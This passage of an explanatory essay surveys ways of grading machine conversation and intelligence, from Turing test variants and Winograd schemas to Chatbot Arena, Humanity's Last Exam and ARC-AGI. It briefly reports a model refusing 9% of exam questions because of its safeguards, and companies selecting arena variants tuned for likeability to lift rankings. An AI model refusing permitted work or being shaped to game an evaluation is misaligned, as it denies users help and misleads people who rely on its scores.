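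Shieber also points out a loophole that doesn't depend on storage. A six-line program could pass two tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other judge.

The argument provides a threshold but no scale for grading machines. A minute or so of free conversation is enough to rule out a lookup table, so a second hour adds nothing on that point. Longer tests need a different justification, such as that they give the machine more chances to contradict itself or forget what the judge told it.

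### Questions about wet towels

Another way to raise the difficulty is to ask better questions. French thought that a judge could expose any machine that hadn't experienced the world as people do by asking about associations that people have but can't explain. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) quotes some of his examples, including rating banana peels, coconut shells and radios as musical instruments, and questions about the smell of newly cut grass, a wet bath towel or a hospital corridor. People find these questions easy, and Turing's rules allow them because judges can ask them by text.

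Turney's program answered them with a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a name, it counted how often words starting with "Flu" appeared within ten words of "actress", "accountant" or "bear". It found matches on 1 of 12,216 pages about glamorous actresses, 4 of 21,682 about accountants and films, and 421 of 508,833 about teddy bears. Turney then rescaled the three proportions to French's ten-point scale, setting the lowest to 1 and the highest to 10.

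This was less impressive than the ratings suggest. One of the three uses of the name would have scored 1 and another 10 whatever the search engine returned, and the actress's score depended on a single page. The name scored only 2 for an accountant in a film with the comedian W. C. Fields, although French thought it suited the character well. Turney also chose the search terms himself, but allowed himself only one attempt per question.

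Still, Turney was right that text contains much information about experiences a machine has never had. Language models learn from far more text than his program could search, and Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to identify the models.

Another reply to French is that his questions test whether a machine is human, not whether it is intelligent. French more or less agreed. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) recounts his analogy of a test for flight that only something indistinguishable from a seagull on radar can pass. Helicopters, bats and beetles can all fly, but they fail this test. Turney likewise thinks that a truly alien intellect would inevitably fail the Turing test.

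The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this complaint is irrelevant because Turing never treated failure at conversation as evidence against intelligence. That defends using the test as a pass mark, but not using it to grade machines by the point at which they fail. On French's questions, a machine that talks sensibly for hours but gives odd ratings to wet towels would score below one that converses less well but gives more ordinary ratings.

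### The wager for 2029

The best-known plan for a longer test comes from a 2002 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that one would. The loser's side pays $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins, according to *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002).

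*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules for the bet. A committee of three people, one for each side of the wager and one neutral, chooses three judges and three human opponents whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three human opponents by text for two hours apiece, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A full session has at least three trials. The computer and the human opponents may invent their life stories. The human opponents must not have had their intelligence enhanced by machines or genetic engineering.

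After the interviews, each judge labels every witness as human or machine and ranks all four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more of the three people.

If the judges rank the computer 3, 1 and 4, for example, its median rank is 3. It meets the second condition if at least two of the people have a median of 3 or lower.

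The ranking is a sensible addition because it makes judges distinguish between participants even if they are trusting enough to label everyone human. A single dull human opponent also affects the result less than in an ordinary three-party test, because the computer has to match at least two people.

The rules are weaker on statistics because they don't state how many of the three trials the computer must pass, although the committee could decide this later. If one pass is enough, a machine that each judge has only a 30% chance of labelling human would have about a 52% chance of meeting the first condition in at least one trial. But a machine indistinguishable from people could easily fail a single trial, just as a person could.

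Nobody appears to have held a session under these rules yet. The longest games by Jones and Bergen lasted 15 minutes, so the models' success in them doesn't decide the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed by Goostman and expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus how the wager would end. In October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

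### Experts who are trying to win

Metaculus also has a question about a test with tougher judges, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that the judges and the human witnesses are all experts on current AI and the ways it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to identify the machine and the human witnesses do their best to show that they are human. These conditions address two weaknesses of most experiments, that judges only make small talk and that human witnesses don't try to seem human.

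The pass mark is low. At least half of the judges have to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses, which means just one of them if there are five. The AI still passes if half of the judges rank it the least human of the six witnesses, although judges who were guessing would rank it last only one time in six.

The model behind *d′* allows a rough comparison with ordinary tests. Judges who can pick the one machine out of six participants half the time have a *d′* of about 1.15, and in a three-party test they would give that machine a win rate of about 21%. ELIZA did about as well in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Scoring 21% against experts over two hours is much harder, but a machine that does so is still far from indistinguishable from a human. Reports of a test's difficulty therefore need to include its pass mark.

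As of October 2025, 175 people had forecast when an AI would pass the test. Their median forecast was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. November 2026 has now arrived, and apparently no one has run the test.

### Voices and bodies

Some forecasting questions let the witnesses send images and audio files as well as text. Harnad's Total Turing Test, the level above the pen-pal test in his hierarchy, goes much further, and only a robot could pass it. The robot would have to recognise objects, handle them and find its way around as people do, and also talk about all this. Harnad thinks words need a connection to the things they refer to, and that a machine gets this connection by perceiving and acting. French's questions about smells test for the same connection through text alone.

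Handling physical objects is a separate kind of difficulty, and nobody has a way to convert it into hours of conversation. Suppose one machine can pass as human for two hours of text conversation but can't pick up a cup, while another picks up cups easily but can pass for only ten minutes. Neither is clearly closer to the human level, so an experimenter should report the conversational and physical results separately.

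Adding speech alone makes a large difference. In *Human or Machine?*, judges took the systems for human between 0% and 38% of the time, compared with 87% for human speakers in English and 70% in Chinese. GPT-4o passed as human in 26% of its English conversations, although it had reached 77% in a two-party text test with a persona. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a model's score in text is clearly a poor guide to its score in speech.

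### Grading by the longest conversation

Researchers could grade a machine by the longest conversation in which it passes with a stated class of judge. A win rate close to 50% would be an unreliable definition of passing, because judges could produce it without finding the machine and the human indistinguishable. A machine like GPT-4.5 might win 73% of its five-minute games, 50% of its 40-minute games and 30% of its two-hour games. The 40-minute score would then come from judges gradually overcoming a wrong idea of what humans are like.

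A better rule is that a machine survives a given length if the data rule out a win rate below 40% there and at every shorter length tested. The experimenter also publishes the win rates, so that readers can see any scores far above 50%. An invented machine might produce these results:

| Judges | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | Longest survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 54% | 51% | 48% | 38% | 1 hour |
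| People with an hour's practice | 50% | 47% | 33% | 24% | 15 minutes |
| AI experts | 37% | 29% | 18% | 11% | None |

By this rule, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5 with personas have survived at least 15 minutes with online workers, since their win rates of 56% and 59% were safely above 40%. GPT-4-Turbo did not survive a test of any length with the practised judges in New Zealand.

Unlike a single percentage, this result shows whether a machine fails because the conversation is too long or because the judge knows too much, which gives developers some idea of what to work on. It can also track improvement after a machine reaches 50% in short games. In the slip model, halving the slip rate roughly doubles the length of conversation a machine can pass but barely changes its win rate in short games once slips are rare. Researchers similarly grade AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete.

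### The cost of long conversations

Long tests take a lot of people's time because a judge and a human witness have to be present throughout. If a machine's true win rate is 50%, an experimenter needs about 155 games to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rate below 40%. At five minutes per game, that takes 26 hours of their combined time. At two hours per game, it takes 620 hours, and the whole table above would take about 3,100. A session under the rules of the 2029 wager takes less time, 126 hours for three trials, but produces only nine verdicts on the machine.

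Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*, tried to avoid most of the human effort a long test requires by having the model write the early part of the conversation. They gave each model the chat history of a real person and told it to imitate that person. In the longest test, the model first wrote 100 turns of conversation between this person and someone else, playing both sides, and then chatted with a real human for ten more turns. The 236 volunteer judges compared these last ten turns with a conversation between two people on the same topic and tried to pick out the one with the machine.

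| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 39% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52% | 32% | 7% |
| Qwen-110B | 45% | 23% | 1% |

Each percentage is the share of judgments in which the machine passed as the human, so it is similar to a win rate. GPT-4 and Claude would get a grade of three turns if there were enough judgments to rule out 40%.

These models are from 2024, and the steep fall at 110 turns may be weak evidence about real conversations of that length. The judges never saw the first 100 turns, so they couldn't have noticed the machine forgetting or contradicting anything said in them. More likely, the models drifted from the person's style as they imitated their own output. When the witnesses took strict turns, Claude's messages were on average 12 words longer than the person's in the 10-turn test and 17 words longer in the 110-turn test, where it fooled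 nobody. In a real conversation, the human's replies might have kept the model closer to a normal style, or given it more chances to make mistakes.

### What remains wrong with the grade

Length is useful as a measure of difficulty only if longer conversations are harder for the machine. The evidence for this is mixed. Wu and colleagues found a large effect of length, but *Human or Machine?* found no significant trend with length in any of its three types of dialogue, and Jones and Bergen found none in their 15-minute games.

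If conversation length has only a small effect on a machine's win rate, the grade becomes very unstable. Suppose the win rate falls by one percentage point each time the conversation doubles in length. With a panel of judges three points easier to fool, the longest conversation the machine passes would rise from 15 minutes to two hours. Human witnesses may also tire after an hour of questions and give short, bored replies, which would help the machine for reasons unrelated to its ability.

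The classes of judge have no natural unit, so nobody knows whether moving from online workers to practised judges is a bigger step than moving from practised judges to AI experts. The classes also change over time, because an expert who knows the typical behaviour of 2026 models may look for the wrong signs in 2029. An experimenter could retest the old models with the new experts if those models are still available.

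The grade also has no end point. A person would win about half of the games against other people however long the games lasted, so no number of hours corresponds to the human level. Surviving one hour does not represent half as much progress as surviving two, and neither result shows how much progress remains.

Making the test harder may make it a worse measure of what people want to know. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by a group of experienced forecasters, calls the adversarial test an odd thing to forecast. Experts might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and an AI they couldn't identify might have little economic effect because of regulation or high running costs. More skilled judges can also detect smaller differences between machine and human, some of which will have nothing to do with how well the machine converses.

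## Graded measures of conversation

Researchers can avoid irrelevant giveaways by scoring a machine's answers directly, without asking anyone to judge whether a human or a machine wrote them. Some of these measures also include a human score for comparison, so they seem better suited than the Turing test to showing how far machines are from human-level conversation.

### The Winograd schema challenge

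In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with puzzles about pronouns. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", followed by the question "What is too large?" People see at once that it is the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes to the suitcase. Such a pair of sentences is called a *Winograd schema*, after Terry Winograd, who used one in his 1972 thesis.

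The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun closer to the pronoun would be right about one version and wrong about the other, so it would score 50% on average. Any other method that ignores the word that changes would also average 50%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's designers, report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that people score around 95%.

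Good schemas are hard to write because the changed word mustn't give the answer away. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were pregnant fails, since pills can't be pregnant. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, produced about three an hour, and researchers usually report scores on a set of just 273 sentences.

In the only contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary round of similar problems. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set. By November the record was 90.1%, which *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) credits to RoBERTa after extra training. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without training specifically for these puzzles.

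On this test of pronoun puzzles, guessing scores 50% on average and people score 95%. Language models had covered half the distance between those scores by May 2019 and 89% of it six months later. This measures progress on pronoun puzzles rather than toward human conversation. Equal gains in score also don't represent equal progress, because simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one of them, a man has sold his house and bought a new one, and the reader has to say which he is moving out of. A Google search found 481,000 results for moving out of "his old house" and two for "his new house".

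Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge failed as a test of common sense. Its designers had assumed that a program would need common sense to resolve the pronouns, because people seem to use it. Language models instead resolved them using patterns learnt from huge amounts of text. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem without solving understanding.

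The paper's examples of AI lacking common sense are from 2022 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since, but the criticism of the challenge doesn't depend on those examples. A few hundred short sentences could never cover everything that people know about objects, families and money, and a program that resolves a pronoun correctly may be unable to use the same knowledge for anything else. Asking programs to explain their answers might have made the challenge harder to beat, but the designers had no clear way to grade explanations.

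### Sensible and specific replies

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) instead scored open conversations with their chatbot Meena. The researchers told participants they would be talking to an experimental chatbot and let them talk about anything. Judges then marked whether each of the chatbot's replies made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would suit many other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The *sensibleness and specificity average* is the mean of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

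Scoring replies for specificity as well as sensibleness penalises evasive answers. The researchers built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings, judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for the chatbot DialoGPT. But none of its replies were specific, so its average across the two measures was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

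In free conversation, people made sense in 97% of their replies and were specific in 75%, for an average of 86%. Meena averaged 79%. The public version of Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize five times, averaged 56%.

The seven-point gap between Meena's score and the human average is not a reliable measure of how far Meena was from human conversation, because the human score came from easier conditions. The people were company volunteers who knew they were talking to another person, whereas people sometimes say odd things to a chatbot to test its limits. A chatbot could also score above the human average. If it made sense as often as people do, and was specific every time it made sense, it would score 97%, but it would probably sound less like a person, because people are often vague.

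### Twenty minutes and four stars

The Alexa Prize, which Amazon launched for university teams in 2016, set a target for whole conversations. Users of Amazon's voice assistant talked to a team's "socialbot" and rated the conversation from one to five stars. To win the $1 million grand prize, a bot had to converse coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn an average rating of at least 4. No team had done so by September 2023, according to *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023).

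Amazon published the winner's average score from the 2017 final, and Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California, Davis* (2018) gives the winner's average score for the following year. For later contests, *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* and *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) report the highest seven-day average user rating. They also give the 90th-percentile conversation length instead of the average length.

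| Contest | Rating | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s | Winner's averages in the final |
| 2018 | 3.1 | 9 min 59 s | Winner's averages in the final |
| Third contest, from 2019 | 3.71 | 14 min 19 s | Best seven-day rating, longest 10% of conversations |
| 2021 | 3.56 | 12 min 7 s | Best seven-day rating, longest 10% of conversations |
| 2023 | 3.50 | 9 min 8 s | Best seven-day rating, longest 10% of conversations |

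Ratings fell in the last two contests even though the technology was improving quickly. Johnston and colleagues think that public access to chatbots based on language models had raised users' expectations. Slower replies from larger models may also have lowered ratings, since users cared about speed. The type of device also mattered. On the day in 2023 when the overall duration figure was 9 minutes 8 seconds, the figure for devices with a screen was 14 minutes 27 seconds.

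A star is therefore not a fixed unit. Amazon chose four stars as a target, and that number does not represent the rating a human conversation partner would earn. Johnston and colleagues reduced the effect of differences in how generously users gave stars by comparing two bots only among users who had rated both, and counting how many preferred each. This partly avoided the problem of stars meaning different things to different users.

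### Pairwise ratings

Masum and colleagues suggested a scale built on such comparisons in *The Turing Ratio* (2003). They thought the Turing test was of limited use for machines much worse or much better than people, and wanted a measure that continued beyond the human level. Chess ratings work this way. They depend on results against other rated players, so they have no maximum, and a program can get one by playing people.

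Masum and colleagues proposed measuring performance on many tasks and giving more weight to common and important ones. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) considers the proposal incomplete because it leaves open which tasks to include and how to weight them. Rating only conversation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since one chatbot may be better at jokes and another at tax questions.

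If chatbot A has the rating R_A and chatbot B has R_B, the usual formula for the chance that A wins a comparison is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The chance is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and one of 400 points gives 91%. A tie usually counts as half a win, so a chatbot with a 100-point lead might win 49% of votes outright, lose 21% and tie the other 30%.

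Every extra 100 points of lead in the ratings multiplies a chatbot's odds of winning by about 1.8, wherever the two chatbots are on the scale. This makes the rating an interval scale of preference, but only if the votes fit the formula. If A wins 64% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 64% of its comparisons with C, then A should win 76% of its comparisons with C. The formula fails if people like A's style when they compare it with B but find it irritating when they compare it with C.

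The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1,000 points to every rating changes none of the predictions. It also has no human level unless people compete. In a three-party Turing test, each system competes against a person, so the results can go on a scale with the human opponents at zero. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 36% of its five-minute games with Jones and Bergen's judges, which puts it 100 points below the people. ELIZA is 210 points below them, and GPT-4.5 with its persona is 173 points above. These ratings are converted win rates and have all the same weaknesses, but they are measured relative to people.

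### The chatbot arena

The website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has applied pairwise rating to language models since 2023. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation, then picks the better model, calls a tie or rejects both before seeing the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected over 240,000 votes, which agreed well with the verdicts of expert raters. Such votes have largely replaced older measures like Google's average and Amazon's stars. Other sites use the same method for programming and scientific questions, and *DSArena* (2026) extends it to data analysis.

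Comparing two models at once helps with the problem of rising expectations that affected the Alexa Prize. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. In the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters, identified imperfectly by internet address, also became harsher over time. But when voters chose a winner, the share choosing the stronger model showed no trend in 2024.

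Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against an average one from May 2023, equivalent to a lead of about 220 points. Over the same period, the share of all votes rejecting both answers went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so a measure of satisfaction would have shown no progress. This is good evidence that a comparison keeps its meaning longer than a rating out of five, though we can't tell from the votes whether people wanted more from the models or were just noticing more of their faults.

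Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed criticism of the arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete there. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 models before releasing Llama 4. When a company tests many versions and releases the one with the best score, part of that score is due to luck. In their simulation, choosing the best version this way raised the score by about 100 points.

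Arena replies in *Our Response* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that the effect fades as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports this estimate. If 50 identical models each had 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, the luckiest would score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the error would be about 25 points, the difference between winning 50% and 54% of comparisons.

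Luck is only part of the problem, however, because versions of a model also differ, and the one that voters like best may simply have the most likeable style. Meta's Maverick model reached second place in April 2025, but many users were unimpressed when they tried it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* suggests this was because the arena had a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". New votes wouldn't remove this advantage, because people really did prefer that version's answers. This case shows that a company can aim for a likeable style, though not how much style affects the rest of the ranking.

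The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that helping models to optimise for people's preferences is "a positive thing". This is a fair defence of a popularity score, but a poor one if readers take the score to measure ability. The operators also pointed out that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, not the highest score the company got in testing. The software developer Simon Willison complained that this does not address the paper's point, and he seems right, since the company can choose to release whichever model scored highest.

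Singh and colleagues also think the biggest companies get too much of the arena's data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. In their experiment, training on arena data raised a model's win rate on a related automated test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that this test has only 500 prompts and no human voters, so the gain may not carry over to the real arena.

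Some of the dispute is only about which models to call open. The critics' figure of about 9% for open models' share of the arena covers only fully open-source models. Adding models whose weights anyone can download brings their total to 38.6%. The operators reject the 9% figure and give 40.9% instead.

The rules have changed somewhat since then. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that a company tested before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. A public list now records retired models; Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had disappeared without notice. But companies can still test any number of versions and see the results privately, so the new rules limit the effect of luck on scores better than the effect of style.

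### Conversations of many turns

An arena vote shows which model lost but not what it did wrong. To find specific faults, researchers use multi-turn benchmarks, which are sets of test conversations with rules for marking the replies. An early one, MT-Bench, uses open-ended questions to test conversation over several turns. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that a language model such as GPT-4 can mark the answers, which is much cheaper than having people do it.

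Recent work focuses on how models behave as a conversation goes on. In 2025 Laban and colleagues reported that language models get lost in multi-turn conversations, and *MT-OSC* (2026) proposes a remedy. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) examines how the earlier part of a conversation affects a model's later replies. Among new benchmarks, *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models follow realistic constraints over several turns, and *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) divides dialogue understanding into six dimensions. A separate score for each ability is more useful to a developer than the percentage of judges fooled.

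Experimenters still have to choose the units, and the same improvement can be small in one unit and large in another. Suppose a user mentions being vegetarian and then asks for ten dinner ideas, one at a time. If a model suggests a vegetarian dish in 95% of its replies and its lapses are independent, it will get all ten right in only about 60% of conversations. Halving the lapses adds 2.5 points to the score per reply but about 18 points to the score per conversation.

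Neither score means much without a human score to compare it with. In Google's experiment, people made sense in 97% of their replies, so by the same arithmetic all seven of a person's replies would make sense about 81% of the time. A perfect score on a multi-turn benchmark may therefore be above the human level. Such a score could even make a machine easier to recognise, and the persona that did so well in the Finnish Turing test forgets details.

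### Preferred, humanlike and competent

People may prefer a chatbot's conversation, mistake it for a person's, or find it accurate and useful. In 2020 it made little difference which of these was measured, because chatbots still talked a lot of nonsense, which does badly on all three. When Adiwardana and colleagues asked judges whether replies looked human-like, the results correlated closely with the sensibleness and specificity average (R² = 0.96).

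There were exceptions even then. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot designed for long-term engagement, averaged only 31%, although volunteers said it showed empathy and personality. Adiwardana and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which chatbots were nearly as engaging as people but not nearly as humanlike.

The three qualities become less closely linked once chatbots rarely talk nonsense. A long, well-organised answer may win a vote in the arena, but it would give the machine away in a Turing test. The persona that helped GPT-4.5 pass, an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, would probably lose votes, since few people want a tax question answered that way. Popular answers can also be inaccurate, because people often ask about things they don't know and can't easily spot a confident mistake. Accuracy and imitation can also diverge, as they did with the image captions.

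An experimenter could measure all three qualities on the same set of replies. Judges would say which of two replies they preferred and which one they thought a person had written, and specialists would check the facts. Including replies written by people would provide a human baseline for each score. That baseline would depend heavily on who the people were, since a doctor would set a much higher standard for medical questions than an unmotivated volunteer.

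## Graded measures of general intelligence

Conversation is only part of what people can do, so some researchers grade machines on general ability instead. Their measures range from a formula that nobody can calculate exactly to a set of software tasks that people have been timed doing. A measure needs steps of equal size to show how fast machines are improving, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has them.

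### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter include their own measure, *universal intelligence*, in their survey of tests. It treats a machine as an agent that acts in an environment, such as a game or a maze, and gets observations and rewards in return. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Σ means adding up the results for every environment μ in a set E. The other symbols have these meanings:

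- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each new observation and reward.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed a fixed limit.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
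- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter need a rule like this because they can't weight infinitely many environments equally. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of assuming the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 scores 0.119. Another with expected rewards of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.104, although most people would probably call it more versatile.

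The measure is graded because it gives every agent a number, however simple the agent is. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. An agent can score well without resembling a person, and no judge's opinion affects the result.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Finding it would require running every shorter candidate to see whether it described the same environment, but some candidates never finish, and no method can always tell which ones. A practical test would use a sample of environments and replace K with something computable. Legg and Hutter suggest a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that also accounts for a program's running time. The C-Test, a set of puzzles about sequences, already uses this measure and has produced plausible results when given to people.

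The score also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but a ten-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 1,024. Two testers who chose different languages could therefore rank the same agents differently.

Universal intelligence has a top score but no human level, so it can't show how far a machine is from human ability. Conversation would also count for very little, because an environment that contains a talking person takes a long program to describe. As a partial remedy, Legg and Hutter suggest measuring complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia. An environment that relies on that knowledge would then have a shorter description and a larger weight.

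### Bits per character

A simpler measure in the same survey, text compression, does have a human level for comparison. Matthew Mahoney proposed it as a replacement for the Turing test, since a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people's guesses at missing text implied about 1 bit. Legg and Hutter point out that a program able to compress a huge collection of dialogue extremely well could estimate which replies were probable, and so could pass a Turing test.

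A bit is a fixed unit, so a program that improved from 1.5 to 1.25 bits would have covered half the distance to the human figure. But this measures progress in prediction rather than conversation. Learning spelling and common phrases can reduce the figure a lot, while remembering what someone said an hour ago might reduce it very little. Developers train language models to predict text, which is nearly the same task, yet the 2025 experiments showed that such models could still fail a Turing test until they were given a persona.

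### Replacing the human judge

The C-Test comes from José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia. In 2000 he called for moving beyond the Turing test to a measure that gives degrees instead of a pass or fail, separates different abilities and doesn't use people as the standard. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), he also wants to replace the human judges. Like Hayes and Ford, he points out that a machine's success may only mean that the judge was bad, and he thinks open conversation varies too much to be a reliable measure.

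Hernández-Orallo uses the video game Pac-Man to illustrate the trouble with human standards. An AI system reached the maximum score of 999,990, while the best human score was 266,330 and an average player scored about 15,693. By these scores, the system was about 4 times as good as the best human and 64 times as good as the average player, but Hernández-Orallo considers such ratios meaningless because the game's designers chose the points arbitrarily. Image recognition has a different problem. People supply the correct labels, so a machine can be "superhuman" only by agreeing with those labels more often than another person does.

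Hernández-Orallo proposes using a machine as the judge and letting it learn during the evaluation. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and another tries to tell them from the originals. Each improves by competing with the other. He calls the version that keeps imitation "Turing testing" and the version without it "adversarial testing". He would also measure how similarly different systems behave and use the results to build a taxonomy of natural and artificial minds, which need not rank them all on a single scale.

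A judge that keeps learning is a good answer to the worry that a cleverer judge would have told the machine from a human. But its standards change, so scores from different years are comparable only if the experimenters keep copies of the old judges. A learning judge may also rely on patterns that don't matter, as the detector GPTZero did with word probabilities. This is a serious drawback for measuring conversation, but a smaller one for adversarial testing, where the machine doesn't have to resemble a person.

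### Humanity's Last Exam

Hernández-Orallo also describes a cycle of "challenge-solve-and-replace", a phrase he takes from David Schlangen. Researchers publish a benchmark, machines reach the human score within a few years, and a harder benchmark replaces it. For example, SuperGLUE replaced the language benchmark GLUE, and the image set CIFAR10 now has a harder companion, CIFAR100. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores hardly show which is better.

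Humanity's Last Exam was designed to postpone saturation. It has 2,500 questions, some with images, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of the benchmark. Specialists wrote them on subjects from mathematics to ancient languages. When Phan and colleagues published the exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

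The organisers tested each question on leading models and rejected any the models could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. Those scores reflected this selection as much as the models' lack of knowledge, which is one problem with concluding that AI covered 72% of the remaining distance in under two years.

The test conditions also changed, since the first models had only the question to work with, while Fable 5.2 could use tools. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run programs. The testers blocked web pages known to discuss the exam and checked the transcripts for copied answers, but a score with tools still measures something different from a score without them.

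A model's score can also depend on how often it refuses to answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% and refused 9% of the questions, apparently because of its safeguards against misuse. If every refusal counted as a mistake, the model was right on 58% of the questions it attempted. In that case, relaxing the safeguards could raise its score without making it more capable.

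The top of the scale, 100%, is above the human level because nobody has expert knowledge of every subject on the exam. A typical person would do very badly, and a typical expert would do well only in one field. A model that scores 74% would far outscore any single person on this exam. It is useful for comparing models on difficult academic questions, but a perfect score would not make a model human-level at anything else, including conversation.

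### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test reasoning instead of knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People can usually do this without special knowledge. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is.

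Scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks have risen very quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The contest's winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so these are not the best scores AI can achieve. Outside the contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 nine months after the benchmark's release.

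These scores depend heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI highlighted the higher figure in its announcement.

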